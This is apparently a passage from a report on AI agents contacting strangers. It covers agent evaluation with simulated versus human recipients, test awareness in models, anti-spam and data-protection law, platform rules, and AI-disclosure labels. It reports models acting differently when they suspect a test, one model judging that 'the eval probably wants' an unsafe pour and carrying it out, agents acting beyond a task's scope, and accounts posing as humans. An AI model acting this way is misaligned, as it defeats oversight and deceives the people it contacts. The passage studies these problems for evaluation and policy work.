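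ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The result was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, it managed 39.0%.

Chance may account for part of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 13% on a task has about a 50% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of those tasks were probably easier than they looked. Chance is a weaker explanation for the results on medium-difficulty tasks, where people made the agent do worse.

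The choice of simulator also affects an agent's measured success rate. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the success rate over all 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The simulator's error was also larger for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for white speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). An operator whose volunteers or neighbours speak differently from the model's default therefore has less reason to trust the simulation.

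Some simulators don't follow their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes simulated customers that leak information, invent facts about the situation or end the conversation early. The agent may still get full marks, but for a different task from the one the tester designed. In the clean-up example, if the simulated coordinator mentions the council's permission unprompted, the test can't show whether the agent would have thought to ask about it.

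When the recipient is simulated, the operator also doesn't find out what a real person would think of the exchange. People judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench's automatic check had marked as failures. Language models rated the quality of the conversations higher than people did. That bias matters for unsolicited email, such as the Christmas letter to Rob Pike, because the recipient's irritation may be the main harm and a simulated recipient might have reacted favorably.

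Both comparisons also omit unsolicited contact, the situation that matters most for this kind of experiment. Their participants played customers who wanted something from the agent. A charity that receives an unexpected email may ignore it, but a helpful language model playing the charity is unlikely to do so. Most of the people the AI Village's agents reached in autumn 2025 apparently never answered. An operator can program silence and refusals into a simulation, but needs a source for how often each should occur.

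### When the agent suspects a test

Järviniemi and colleagues explain that an agent's suspicion can distort the results in either direction. An agent that believes the charity is fake may treat it worse than it would a real one, which would make the test overstate the danger. An agent that believes someone is testing its restraint may behave better than usual, which would make the test understate the danger.

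In the simulations, most models considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated in more than half of their runs. The same run often included both statements that a service was real and statements that it was simulated, so a single remark is weak evidence of what an agent believed. AISI had the same difficulty inferring beliefs in the real incident.

Test awareness doesn't always change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) examined models that control simulated robots. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of runs with signs of test awareness were unsafe, compared with 39% of other runs. The model may have been more careful when it suspected a test, or those runs may have involved more obvious hazards. In one run, the model reasoned that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

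OpenAI has tested how convincing simulated tool results can be. It took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra produce a new one while another model simulated the tools. A judge model compared each new version with the original and picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

Yet GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, nearly 13 times the 0.76% rate in the original conversations. Much of the difference probably comes from the model, because several models had produced the originals and GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness in only 2.8% of the same simulated tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found a smaller gap with a similar method. Its simulated rates were within 2.6 times the real ones, while conventional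 tests produced much higher rates.

Conventional tests work poorly on the newest models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of its GPT-6 Astra runs at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence about the model either way.

Test awareness is increasing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6 Astra was already aware of many tests, sometimes without saying so, and expects future versions always to be aware unless OpenAI changes course. "Always" is a guess, but silent awareness is a problem for these measurements because the rates come from what the models wrote in their reasoning.

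Operators can reduce suspicion that comes from a clumsy simulation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes this from suspicion that comes from the task itself, and proposes running the model inside the same software it would use in real work. It also describes scoring each simulated event for realism before the agent sees it, and replaying real past sessions with a test added at the end. An operator could replay volunteers' old correspondence in this way, if everyone in it agreed.

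Suspicion that comes from the task itself is harder to remove, since a request to break into a network looks like a test even in real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that this need not invalidate the results if the agent would meet the same tasks in real use and be equally suspicious of them. A park clean-up is an ordinary task, so most of the suspicion should come from odd details, such as a charity that answers every email within seconds.

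Live experiments aren't a reliable alternative, because an agent on the open internet may wrongly decide that what it reaches is simulated. AISI notes in OpenAI's card that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated, then acted outside the task's scope. The operator can't be sure what the agent believes in either setting, but an agent that guesses wrong in a simulation harms nobody.

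### Volunteers as recipients

Using volunteers avoids many of the simulator's faults. Volunteers have real mailboxes, take two days to answer, misread things and lose interest. Their replies contain fewer artificial details for the agent to notice, and they can tell the operator afterwards which emails annoyed them.

Tests with real people are also expensive and slow. Seshadri and colleagues recruited roughly 340 people, who each needed 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations. Testing one agent on 18 tasks therefore took at least 200 hours of human time, and researchers would have to start again if they changed the agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, in which researchers compare agents broadly with simulators and then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each domain. If the agents rank differently with people than with simulators, the simulated results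 aren't good enough.

A greater drawback is that volunteers know they are in a study. Someone who agreed to receive email from an AI will probably open it and be more patient with it than Pike was. Volunteers are also unrepresentative. Those in *Agents of Chaos* were AI researchers trying to make the agents misbehave, which is useful for finding faults but not for learning how a charity would respond.

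The operator can preserve some of the surprise by asking for consent early and keeping the details vague. Volunteers could agree to receive several messages over the next two months, some written by people and some by an AI, from senders they won't recognise. After a few weeks, most will have stopped watching for the messages. The operator must still let volunteers leave early and give them an explanation at the end.

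### Questions that need strangers

Most questions about agents and email don't need a stranger to answer them.

| Question | What is enough to answer it |
|---|---|
| Whom does the agent write to when nobody restricts it? | Mail capture |
| Does it write again after a refusal? | A scripted refusal |
| Can it settle a delivery with someone who leaves out details? | A simulated recipient, with volunteers as a check |
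| Can people understand its emails and act on them? | Volunteers |
| How many unprepared people answer, and how do they feel about it? | Strangers |

Mail capture is particularly useful for the first question, because the agent makes the harmful decision before anyone replies. It can't show whom the agent would write to after a real conversation, but a simulated recipient who suggests another contact can partly test this.

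The last question does need unprepared people, but an operator may not have to send anything new. Agents have already written to Sebo, Shevlin, Smith and many others. A researcher could interview these recipients with their consent, or ask a platform like iLands how many of its agents' emails got an answer. The platform's records would be the better source, because the people who complain in public are not typical.

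Some tasks require public participation but not unsolicited messages. For example, a neighborhood clean-up fails if nobody comes, and a simulation can't establish whether real residents would. The agent could write a notice for the operator to post on a local events page, where people look for things to do, and the operator could count who turns up.

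## Anti-spam law and platform rules for agent accounts

An operator who wants an agent to write to strangers has to obey anti-spam law, and countries differ most on whether the first message requires consent. The United States has an opt-out rule: a company may send a stranger an advertisement but must stop if the stranger objects. Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly require consent beforehand. These laws cover advertising, so many of the letters that agents have sent to philosophers and programmers fall outside them, though some laws define advertising much more broadly than others.

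### Opting out in the United States

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which appears in the United States Code as *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022), covers email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. According to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, it isn't limited to bulk mail, so a single email can violate it, and it makes no exception for email between companies. A link to a company's website doesn't by itself make an email commercial.

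When an email mixes advertising with other content, the FTC considers how a reasonable recipient would interpret it. The email is commercial if the subject line suggests an advertisement, or if the body seems mainly intended to promote something. The Act therefore still covers an agent's sales pitch if it opens with a compliment.

A commercial email to someone who hasn't agreed to receive it must meet four main requirements:

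- The sender's name and address, the routing information and the subject line are accurate.
- The text makes clear that the message is an advertisement.
- It gives the sender's valid postal address, which can be a post office box.
- It explains how to opt out, by a method that works for at least 30 days.

The sender has 10 business days to act on an opt-out, and can't charge for it or require more than a reply or a visit to a single web page.

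Under the rule on accurate headers, even a technically correct header counts as misleading if someone obtained the sending address under false pretences. An agent could therefore break the law by pretending to be a person to sign up for a mailbox and then advertising from it.

The Act also penalises two ways of finding addresses, but only when the email is already unlawful. One is automated collection from a website whose operator has promised not to share users' addresses. The other is using software to generate many possible addresses by combining names, letters and numbers. An agent that repeatedly guesses someone's address comes close to the second.

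The FTC gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per email. Such penalties normally rise with inflation, but the government cancelled the 2026 adjustment because a shutdown left it without price data for October 2025, according to a notice from the communications regulator, the FCC (2026). State attorneys general and internet access providers can also sue, but ordinary recipients can't.

Slawson (2024), in *Political Spam*, argues that the Act had little discernible effect on the volume or character of unsolicited email. The Act also overrode most stricter state laws, except those against deception.

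### Consent in Canada

Canada's anti-spam law covers more messages than the American one. Under Justice Canada's *An Act to promote the efficiency and adaptability of the Canadian economy* (2010), a message is commercial if one of its purposes is to encourage commercial activity, whether or not anyone expects a profit. Sending a commercial message requires the recipient's consent. A request for consent also counts as a commercial message, so an agent can't email a stranger to ask permission to send a pitch.

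The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission enforces Canada's anti-spam law. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Canada’s Anti-Spam Legislation* explains that the law also covers text messages and private messages on services such as LinkedIn, but not posts on someone's Facebook wall. The law applies to messages sent into Canada from abroad, so an operator in California has to follow it when their agent messages someone in Toronto.

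Consent can be implied, most usefully when someone has published their address. CRTC's *From Canada’s Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL) Guidance on Implied Consent* requires that the address appear without a nearby statement refusing commercial messages and that the message be relevant to the person's work. In the CRTC's example, a training company may offer a company's marketing officer a course on social media marketing, but not offer the chief operating officer a course for administrative assistants.

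A Canadian appeal court has interpreted the second condition strictly. According to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal Confirms Constitutionality of Canada’s Anti-Spam Legislation*, a recipient's job title isn't enough to show that a message is relevant to their work. An agent that has found only a person's name and the job title "researcher" would probably fail this test.

The sender has to prove consent, and the CRTC suggests keeping a screenshot or a record of the date, the email address and the URL where it appeared. An operator's program could save this evidence automatically whenever the agent takes an email address from a page. Each message must also identify the sender, give contact details that stay valid for 60 days and include a way to unsubscribe.

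Canadian law counts a message as sent once transmission begins, even if the address doesn't exist, so a sales pitch to an address the model made up is a violation even though nobody receives it. The law exempts a message that consists solely of an inquiry about the recipient's business. The Stockholm café's agent could therefore have asked a Canadian wholesaler for its prices without first getting its consent.

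The maximum penalty is 1 million Canadian dollars for an individual and 10 million for a company, but the CRTC must consider the offender's ability to pay. Justice Canada says the purpose of a penalty is to promote compliance, not to punish.

### Consent in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone sends marketing email to a natural person. A company may email existing customers about similar products without this consent if they can easily refuse, both when they give their address and in every message. Each member state decides how to protect companies and other organisations. The directive also bans marketing email that conceals who sent it or gives no valid address for asking the sender to stop.

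The rule does not depend on who or what writes the text. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that the protection must apply "regardless of the technologies used", and that courts should interpret the covered types of communication broadly as technology changes. An operator would struggle to argue that the rule does not cover an agent's mail.

The UK kept a version of this rule after it left the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces it, explains in *Electronic mail marketing* that the rule protects sole traders and some partnerships as well as private individuals. An agent may send marketing to companies and universities without consent, so an academic's work address has less protection than a freelance writer's. However, an address that contains a person's name is personal data, and *Privacy and data protection in direct marketing* notes that an employee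 with such an address can refuse marketing sent to it.

British law defines marketing unusually broadly. The ICO's *Key concepts for direct marketing using electronic mail* includes the promotion of "aims and ideals" as well as things for sale. An agent that invites people to a park clean-up or asks them to donate to a charity may therefore be sending marketing. The rule covers texts and private messages on social media, and applies even if the sender has only a general address with no name in it.

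Since 5 February 2026 the maximum fine has been £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). Actual fines have been far smaller, and were for sending far more messages than an experiment would. RPC's *ICO issues fines over electronic marketing breaches* reports that in January 2026 the regulator fined two companies £120,000 and £105,000 for sending millions of unlawful messages.

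### Collecting addresses

Data protection law in the EU and the UK applies before anti-spam law does, because an agent handles personal data as soon as it records someone's address. Data protection law also covers messages that don't advertise anything.

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a report on AI agents, restates the main duties. An organisation needs a clear purpose for the data and must collect only what that purpose requires. If it did not get the data from the people themselves, it must tell them within a reasonable period what it is doing with it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that uses such data to contact someone must give them this information no later than the first message. The agent's first email to a person in Europe should therefore name the operator, say where the agent found the address and explain how to object.

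The ICO uses "invisible processing" to describe cases where people never learn that an organisation has their data. An agent with a browser can easily cause this, because it may note the names and addresses of 50 people before it writes to one. Dry runs and mail capture cause the same problem by leaving the operator with a file of strangers' addresses. The operator should delete the addresses once someone has counted and classified them.

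A published email address is still personal data, and a data protection authority advised researchers who had recruited participants using addresses from public GitHub commits not to do it again. Hobbyists may have more freedom because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. But that exemption would be hard to claim for an agent that writes to strangers and posts the results online.

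### Texts and synthetic voices in the United States

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which governs phone calls in the United States, is stricter than American email law. On 8 February 2024 the FCC declared that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Act. Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) quotes the rule that nobody may use such a voice to call a home line without the person's prior express consent, unless an exception applies. The Act also restricts the use of such voices in calls to mobile phones.

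Squire Patton Boggs adds in *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) that telemarketing calls need written consent. The law firm also notes that the decision doesn't require consent for AI to write text, though it is commonly misread that way.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) notes that the Act's rules cover informational as well as marketing texts. However, the consent rule applies to texts sent with an "automatic telephone dialing system", and in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An agent that finds one number on a web page and texts it probably doesn't qualify. Advertising texts can still break separate rules on the national do-not-call list.

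Mistakes are riskier with calls and texts than with email because recipients can sue. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act allows them $500 for each unlawful call or text, and a court can triple that if the violation was deliberate.

### Four test messages

Suppose an agent sends four messages to people who have never heard of it:

- a note that thanks a programmer for their work, like the one Rob Pike received
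- an email that offers a freelance writer research for a fee
- an email that asks a professor about an argument in a recent paper
- a text that invites someone to Saturday's clean-up, sent to a personal mobile number from a volunteer group's website

| Message | United States | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note | No anti-spam rule applies | No anti-spam rule applies | Data protection only |
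| Paid-work pitch | Lawful with a postal address, an opt-out and a clear sign that it is an advertisement | Needs consent, which a published address may imply | Needs the freelancer's consent |
| Research question | No anti-spam rule applies | No anti-spam rule applies | Data protection only |
| Text about the clean-up | Probably needs no consent | No anti-spam rule applies | Probably marketing, so needs consent |

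The thank-you note may fall under these laws if it promotes anything. The AI Village's agents have competed to sell merchandise, and one of them might add a line about its shop. In the United States, a brief mention at the end probably wouldn't change the note's primary purpose. In Canada, the CRTC considers a message commercial if it contains even a single tagline promoting a product.

Ernie Smith of Tedium received one such pitch from an iLands agent called Leo Ashford, with the subject line "Your 404 page repeats a myth I busted (receipts inside)". The email corrected a story on Smith's site about the origin of the 404 error, then offered the agent's services as a researcher. The subject line suggests a correction, but the email as a whole seems to be an advertisement, so the FTC would probably treat it as commercial.

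If Smith lived in Canada, the sender could argue that Smith had published his address and that an offer of research was relevant to his work. In the UK, Smith would probably count as a sole trader, so the same email would be unlawful without his consent. An operator whose agent writes to people in several countries should follow the strictest rule, since an email address often doesn't show where its owner lives.

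An email that asks a research question is the easiest to defend, as long as the question is real. If a company sends the email and goes on to describe its own product, the email becomes a sales pitch. An agent that writes to a professor in Europe also has to explain where it got the address.

A text message inviting someone to pick up litter sells nothing, so Canadian anti-spam law does not cover it, but British law does because the message promotes an aim. If the agent instead phoned an American volunteer's mobile with a synthetic voice, it would need the volunteer's consent unless an exemption applied.

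### Who is liable when the agent chose the recipient

Anti-spam statutes impose duties on people and organisations, so an agent itself can't break them. The ICO rejects the idea that agents should count as legal entities and expects organisations to remain responsible even if they try to blame the software. It reasons that operators may not control everything an agent does, but they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

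Canada's statute fits this reasoning best because it forbids anyone to "cause or permit" an unlawful message. An operator who gives an agent a working mailbox and lets it find its own contacts has arguably permitted whatever it sends. Another provision, quoted by Justice Canada, makes people liable for their "agent", but the word is used there in its older legal sense of a person or company that acts for someone else, so the provision probably doesn't apply to software.

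CAN-SPAM applies to whoever "initiates" an email, which means originating it, transmitting it or procuring someone else to do so. A court could hold an operator liable for originating or transmitting an email that the operator's own program sends. The procurement part of the definition doesn't fit this case, because it covers paying or inducing "another person" and a program isn't a person.

The Act exempts "routine conveyance", which protects mail providers, but only when another person has identified the recipients or supplied their addresses. An operator who says that its agent, and no human, chose the recipient therefore gives up this exemption. A platform such as iLands could also lose it, because its founder denied that any human had directed its agents' emails to Jeff Sebo. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

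To win damages, a state attorney general usually has to show that the defendant knew or should have known about the violation. An operator whose agent was told to research park clean-ups and unexpectedly advertised something could reasonably argue that nobody foresaw it. That defence was stronger before 2026. Agents have now sent so many sales pitches that an operator who gives an agent a mailbox and a need for money can hardly claim to be surprised when it sends one.

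Precautions also help an operator's defence. Under Canadian law, someone who proves due diligence isn't liable, and an American court may reduce damages if the defendant had reasonable procedures to prevent violations. An allowlist with a log of refusals would be good evidence of such precautions, while a prompt instruction to obey the law would be weaker.

Others would place more of the burden on the companies that supply agents. The ICO doubts that members of the public have the skill to govern an agent without help, and Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* interprets this as a sign that suppliers may have to build in controls. The argument is convincing for an iLands user, who gets an agent, a mailbox and a reason to sell from the same company, but it doesn't apply to someone like Alexander Yue, who wrote his agent's code himself.

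The FTC says that the company whose product an email promotes and the company that sends it can both be liable, and that neither can transfer its responsibility by contract. This scheme has a gap when agents sell their own services. CAN-SPAM defines the sender as the person who initiates an email and whose product it promotes, and it requires the email to include that person's postal address. An agent has no postal address, so the user or the platform has to supply one.

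### What platforms allow

Platforms can forbid messages that the law permits, including messages that don't advertise anything. The table summarises the rules of five large services as of 2025. Companies revise these terms often, so an operator needs to read the current version before opening an account.

| Service | Accounts for agents | Marking | Contact with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | No separate type of account | None required | No spam or unsolicited commercial mail |
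| X (formerly Twitter) | Allowed through the official programming interface | The account must disclose that it is a bot and who is responsible for it | No automated private messages to people who haven't invited them |
| Discord | Allowed as bot accounts | Discord adds a tag beside the name | No spam |
| Telegram | Allowed as bot accounts | The username normally ends in "bot" | The person has to write first |
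| GitHub | Allowed as "machine accounts" that a human sets up | None required for a machine account | No unsolicited email to addresses taken from the site |

Platform rules often depend on how the agent operates the account. X banned automation that scripts its website, and Discord banned programs that run ordinary user accounts. An agent that controls a browser with a mouse and keyboard could therefore break the terms of either service, even if its profile called it a bot. To comply, an operator has to connect the agent through the official interface, which also makes it easier to add a check on outgoing messages.

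Limits on the number of accounts affect experiments with several agents. GitHub's terms allowed each person or organisation one free personal account and one free machine account for automated tasks, so an operator with 27 agents could not give each one a free account. A human had to accept the terms for the machine account and take responsibility for its actions. Google allowed people to have several Gmail accounts, but not to use them to get around its limits.

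GitHub's ban on unsolicited email covers some messages that American anti-spam law allows. For example, an operator could lose their GitHub account for sending a thank-you note to an address from a GitHub commit. Telegram goes further by blocking bots from starting private conversations. This protects strangers about as much as a reply-only rule does in email, but it doesn't rely on the operator to comply.

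### Enforcement so far

Enforcement against agent accounts has come from platforms. Mastodon's administrators blocked sign-ups by iLands agents, and Reddit banned the accounts from the Zurich experiment. Google suspended Fiu's mailbox during its public security test because the traffic looked fraudulent. Such automated defences can miss a polite email that breaks the rules.

No regulator appears to have fined anyone for an email sent to a recipient that an agent chose. Regulators usually pursue senders of very large volumes, and an experimenter whose agent sends three unlawful emails faces little risk of a fine, though that does not justify sending them.

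Much of what recipients resent is legal. An American operator could legally have an agent write a different thank-you note to each of a thousand programmers without their consent, a postal address or a way to opt out. CAN-SPAM mainly regulates commercial messages, although Congress listed the time people spend reviewing and discarding unwanted mail among the harms when it passed the law. Slawson attributes the omission of political email to lawmakers' fear that the courts would strike down the law for limiting free speech.

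An operator can voluntarily apply the rules for commercial email to every first message by naming a responsible person, giving a working address and keeping a permanent record of refusals. Shevlin would then have known at once who had run the agent that wrote to him, but this would have done little for Pike, who objected to receiving the email at all.

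## Labelling messages as written by an AI

An AI label is a statement, in or attached to a message, that an AI wrote or sent the message. Nearly all the agent emails that recipients published in 2026 had one. An accurate label can still leave out most of what the recipient needs to know. The email Shevlin received was labelled, for example, but it didn't tell him who ran the agent.

### Four facts a label can give

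A recipient may want to know

- that an AI wrote the text
- that an AI chose to send it, and chose this recipient
- who the operator is
- how to reach a human or refuse further messages.

The first two facts are easy to confuse. For *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), Wang, Liang and colleagues emailed researchers in 2024 with links to feedback on their preprints. A language model wrote the feedback, but Wang's team chose the preprints at random and planned the emails. "An AI wrote this feedback" would describe that project fairly. A similar label on the letter to Shevlin would leave out that no human had picked him. The lack of a human decision was also Willison's main complaint about the AI Village's emails.

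The operator's name lets the recipient judge the purpose of the message and complain to the right person. The contact details have to reach a human, so a reply address that only the agent reads is not enough. Kgomo would add a fifth fact, the limits of what the operator has authorised the agent to do.

All four facts fit in fewer than 50 words. The agent organising a park clean-up could begin each first message like this:

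> An AI agent wrote this email and chose to send it to you. Maria Lind runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. You can reach her at maria@example.org. If you reply "stop", none of her agents will write to you again.

The outbound check should insert this text, because a model may omit or reword it. An agent that uses a webmail page bypasses that check. The operator can set an automatic signature there, but signatures usually go at the end of a message, and the agent could delete it. The operator can keep the promise in the label's last sentence only if all the agents share a stop-contact list.

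### Honest answers to direct questions

Some operators ask for much less than a label. Tenner, the agent that wrote to Schneier from its own mail server, had a rule never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. Its email nevertheless identified it as an AI in the first sentence. Later in the email, Tenner wrote that declaring itself in the first line of everything it posted was "one of my three rules", but that rule was not among the three it had just listed. If the list is accurate, the model chose to add the label, and a different model under the same rules might leave it out.

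A rule that forbids agents from denying they are AIs protects only people who already suspect an AI, and few people do. Molnar's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* describes two experiments in which most people, including those who used AI for their own writing, didn't consider that a personal message might come from an AI. Someone who does suspect it must also write back and get an answer, and Shevlin, for example, never received one.

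### What the agents disclosed

The table compares messages that Willison, Kgomo, Schneier, Fast Company and Retraction Watch printed or described.

| Message | What it disclosed | Where | Operator named? | Way to refuse or reach a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village to Rob Pike | An AI system; conversations are public by default | Sender name and a notice at the foot | The project and its web address, but no person | None given |
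| Christopher of iLands to Kgomo | An AI agent | Third paragraph and a line at the foot | The platform, but not the user | A promise to accept "no" |
| Yue's agent to Shevlin | A language model running autonomously | Second paragraph | No | None reported |
| Tenner to Schneier | An autonomous agent that sent the email itself | First sentence | No | None given |
| A second agent to Schneier | An autonomous AI agent | Last paragraph | No | Replies go to the agent |
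| Sam Ellis to Toby Ord | An AI agent working as a journalist | In its introduction | It mentioned an operator, apparently without a name | An offer to bring in a human |
| Zurich accounts to Reddit users | Nothing; many posed as people | Nowhere | No | None |

None of these messages is known to have named a person responsible for it. The AI Village came closest, since the web address led to the organisers. Its notice also warned, unusually, that replies might become public. Any experiment that publishes its correspondence should include such a warning, because it may affect whether someone replies.

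The labels varied as much in position as in content. Schneier could tell that Tenner was an AI from the first sentence of its email, but had to read almost to the end of the second agent's email to learn the same. iLands has since added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed and which goes beyond the promise in Christopher's email.

The table probably overstates how often agents' messages are labelled as written by an AI. Someone who gets an unlabelled email from an agent will usually assume a person wrote it and have no reason to publish it. The Zurich comments are in the table only because the researchers revealed them afterwards.

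### Accounts named after a model

In Pike's inbox, the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5", followed by the word "Model". The address ended in agentvillage.org, but many mail programs show the name more prominently than the address. Willison saw several comments from people outraged that Anthropic would email someone like this. Anthropic had made the model, but the non-profit Sage ran the experiment, and Anthropic had nothing to do with it. Willison called the sender name a bad design choice.

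Pike's post attacked people spending trillions on equipment, a description that fits the AI industry much better than a non-profit. His anger may have had little to do with the sender name, but the name did not identify Sage.

A model's name identifies a product that thousands of unrelated operators use. In the Village's group chat, the name helps viewers tell several models apart. But a stranger who sees the name in an email learns that an AI is involved and may reasonably conclude that the model's maker sent the message. Yue's agent and Tenner also introduced themselves as Claude without naming an operator, so their recipients could have made the same mistake.

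Human names such as Christopher or Sam Ellis have the opposite problem, because they make the agent look like a person in a list of unread mail. A sender name like "Maria Lind's AI agent" avoids both problems and gives two of the four facts before the recipient opens the email. Researchers who want to credit the model can do so in the text.

### Bot-disclosure laws in the United States

California's bot statute is often described as a ban on undisclosed bots, but it is much narrower than that. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

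1. The person uses a bot to communicate online with someone in California.
2. The person intends to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity.
3. The purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.
4. The aim of the deception is to encourage a purchase or sale in a commercial transaction, or to influence a vote in an election.

A clear and conspicuous disclosure removes liability under California's bot law, which has applied since July 2019. The law defines a bot as an automated online account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person" (Akin Gump, *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, 2019).

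An agent that sends a thank-you email isn't selling anything or seeking a vote, so the email would be legal under this statute even if the agent signed it with an invented human name. The Zurich comments would probably have been legal too, despite the invented personas, because they offered nothing for sale and were about opinions rather than a particular election.

A California bill would have closed this gap. According to *California AB 410* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure that it disclosed itself at first contact, answered truthfully when asked, and did not try to mislead people about being a bot. Each violation would have cost $1,000. However, the bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could take for human, and it defined "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application,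 which may not include private email. The state Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but a Senate committee held it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

Newer state laws mostly protect customers. The *Maine Revised Statutes* (Maine Legislature, 2025) require a notice when a business uses a chatbot that a reasonable consumer could take for a human, but only in trade and commerce. Utah requires disclosure in ordinary consumer dealings only after a "clear and unambiguous request", according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, a law firm's overview on Wiley Connect. This is close to Tenner's rule against denial. For sensitive conversations in regulated occupations, such as health or legal services, Utah requires prominent disclosure even if nobody asks.

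The same overview describes laws on companion chatbots in New York, Connecticut and, from January 2027, Washington, which require a disclosure at the start of an interaction and reminders if it continues. A single thank-you email is far from companionship, but an agent that remembered a recipient, asked unprompted questions about their feelings and kept up a personal correspondence for months might count as a companion chatbot under New York's definition if its designers meant it to simulate a relationship.

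A broader rule in Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required disclosure whenever consumers interacted with an AI system intended for that purpose, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) explains. The governor replaced the act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to apply, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026).

California passed more chatbot laws in 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) lists one that requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose their customer-service chatbots, and another that forbids companion chatbots used by children from claiming to be human. Neither law would affect an experimenter who emails programmers.

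### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

European law is much broader and covers messages that don't sell anything. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved on 20 July, apply the AI Act's transparency obligations to agents that manage correspondence, make bookings or negotiate. According to the guidelines, such an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. If the provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, the agent needs instructions to disclose that it is artificial whenever such interaction is reasonably likely. The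 guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission gives an email with an AI label at the top as an example of proper disclosure. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, and neither is an invisible watermark, a vague word like "assistant" or a remark that the system "uses LLMs". The Village's email to Pike predates these rules. If the Village sent the same email to a programmer in Berlin today, the sender name and web address would help, but the notice would come after six paragraphs, and moving it to the top would bring the email closer to the Commission's example.

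The thank-you email must also count as an interaction, which requires that the system can take part in a two-way exchange, even if a person doesn't start it. An agent that reads its inbox and answers replies qualifies, while a program that sends one letter and accepts no answer may not. Writing "no reply needed", as another Village agent did to The Carpentries, shouldn't matter if the agent would respond.

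The Commission doesn't require a label if a person properly reviews an AI's draft and sends it as the main correspondent. The duty to label still applies if a person could step in but doesn't. An operator who only glances at each draft before letting the agent send it would be unwise to rely on this exception.

The duty falls on the provider, who may also be the operator. An organisation that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name is a provider. iLands is probably the provider of its users' agents. Providers outside the EU are covered if people in the EU use the system's output, although the Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough by itself. An American operator who lets an agent write to anyone in the world would have difficulty arguing that an email to someone in Berlin was unforeseeable.

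Hobbyists may also have to tell people that they are interacting with an AI. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal activities, but only from the duties of "deployers", its term for those who use a system. This disclosure duty falls on providers, so a student who writes an agent at home could still have it. It is unclear how regulators would treat such a student.

A separate paragraph of Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that, for this rule only, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A voluntary code of practice covers these marks and the labelling of deepfakes and of published text on matters of public interest. The code doesn't cover the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI,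 so the provider of an email agent has to choose its own method. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Even a good label is easy to fake, since anyone can type any operator's name. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold proof of an agent's identity and of what it is allowed to do. In the meantime, an operator can list the agent's address on a website the recipient has some reason to trust, such as a university page.

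### What the Act allows researchers to leave out

The AI Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in a spoken conversation. The researchers need not disclose the AI during the study, but any other use of the same system needs a label.

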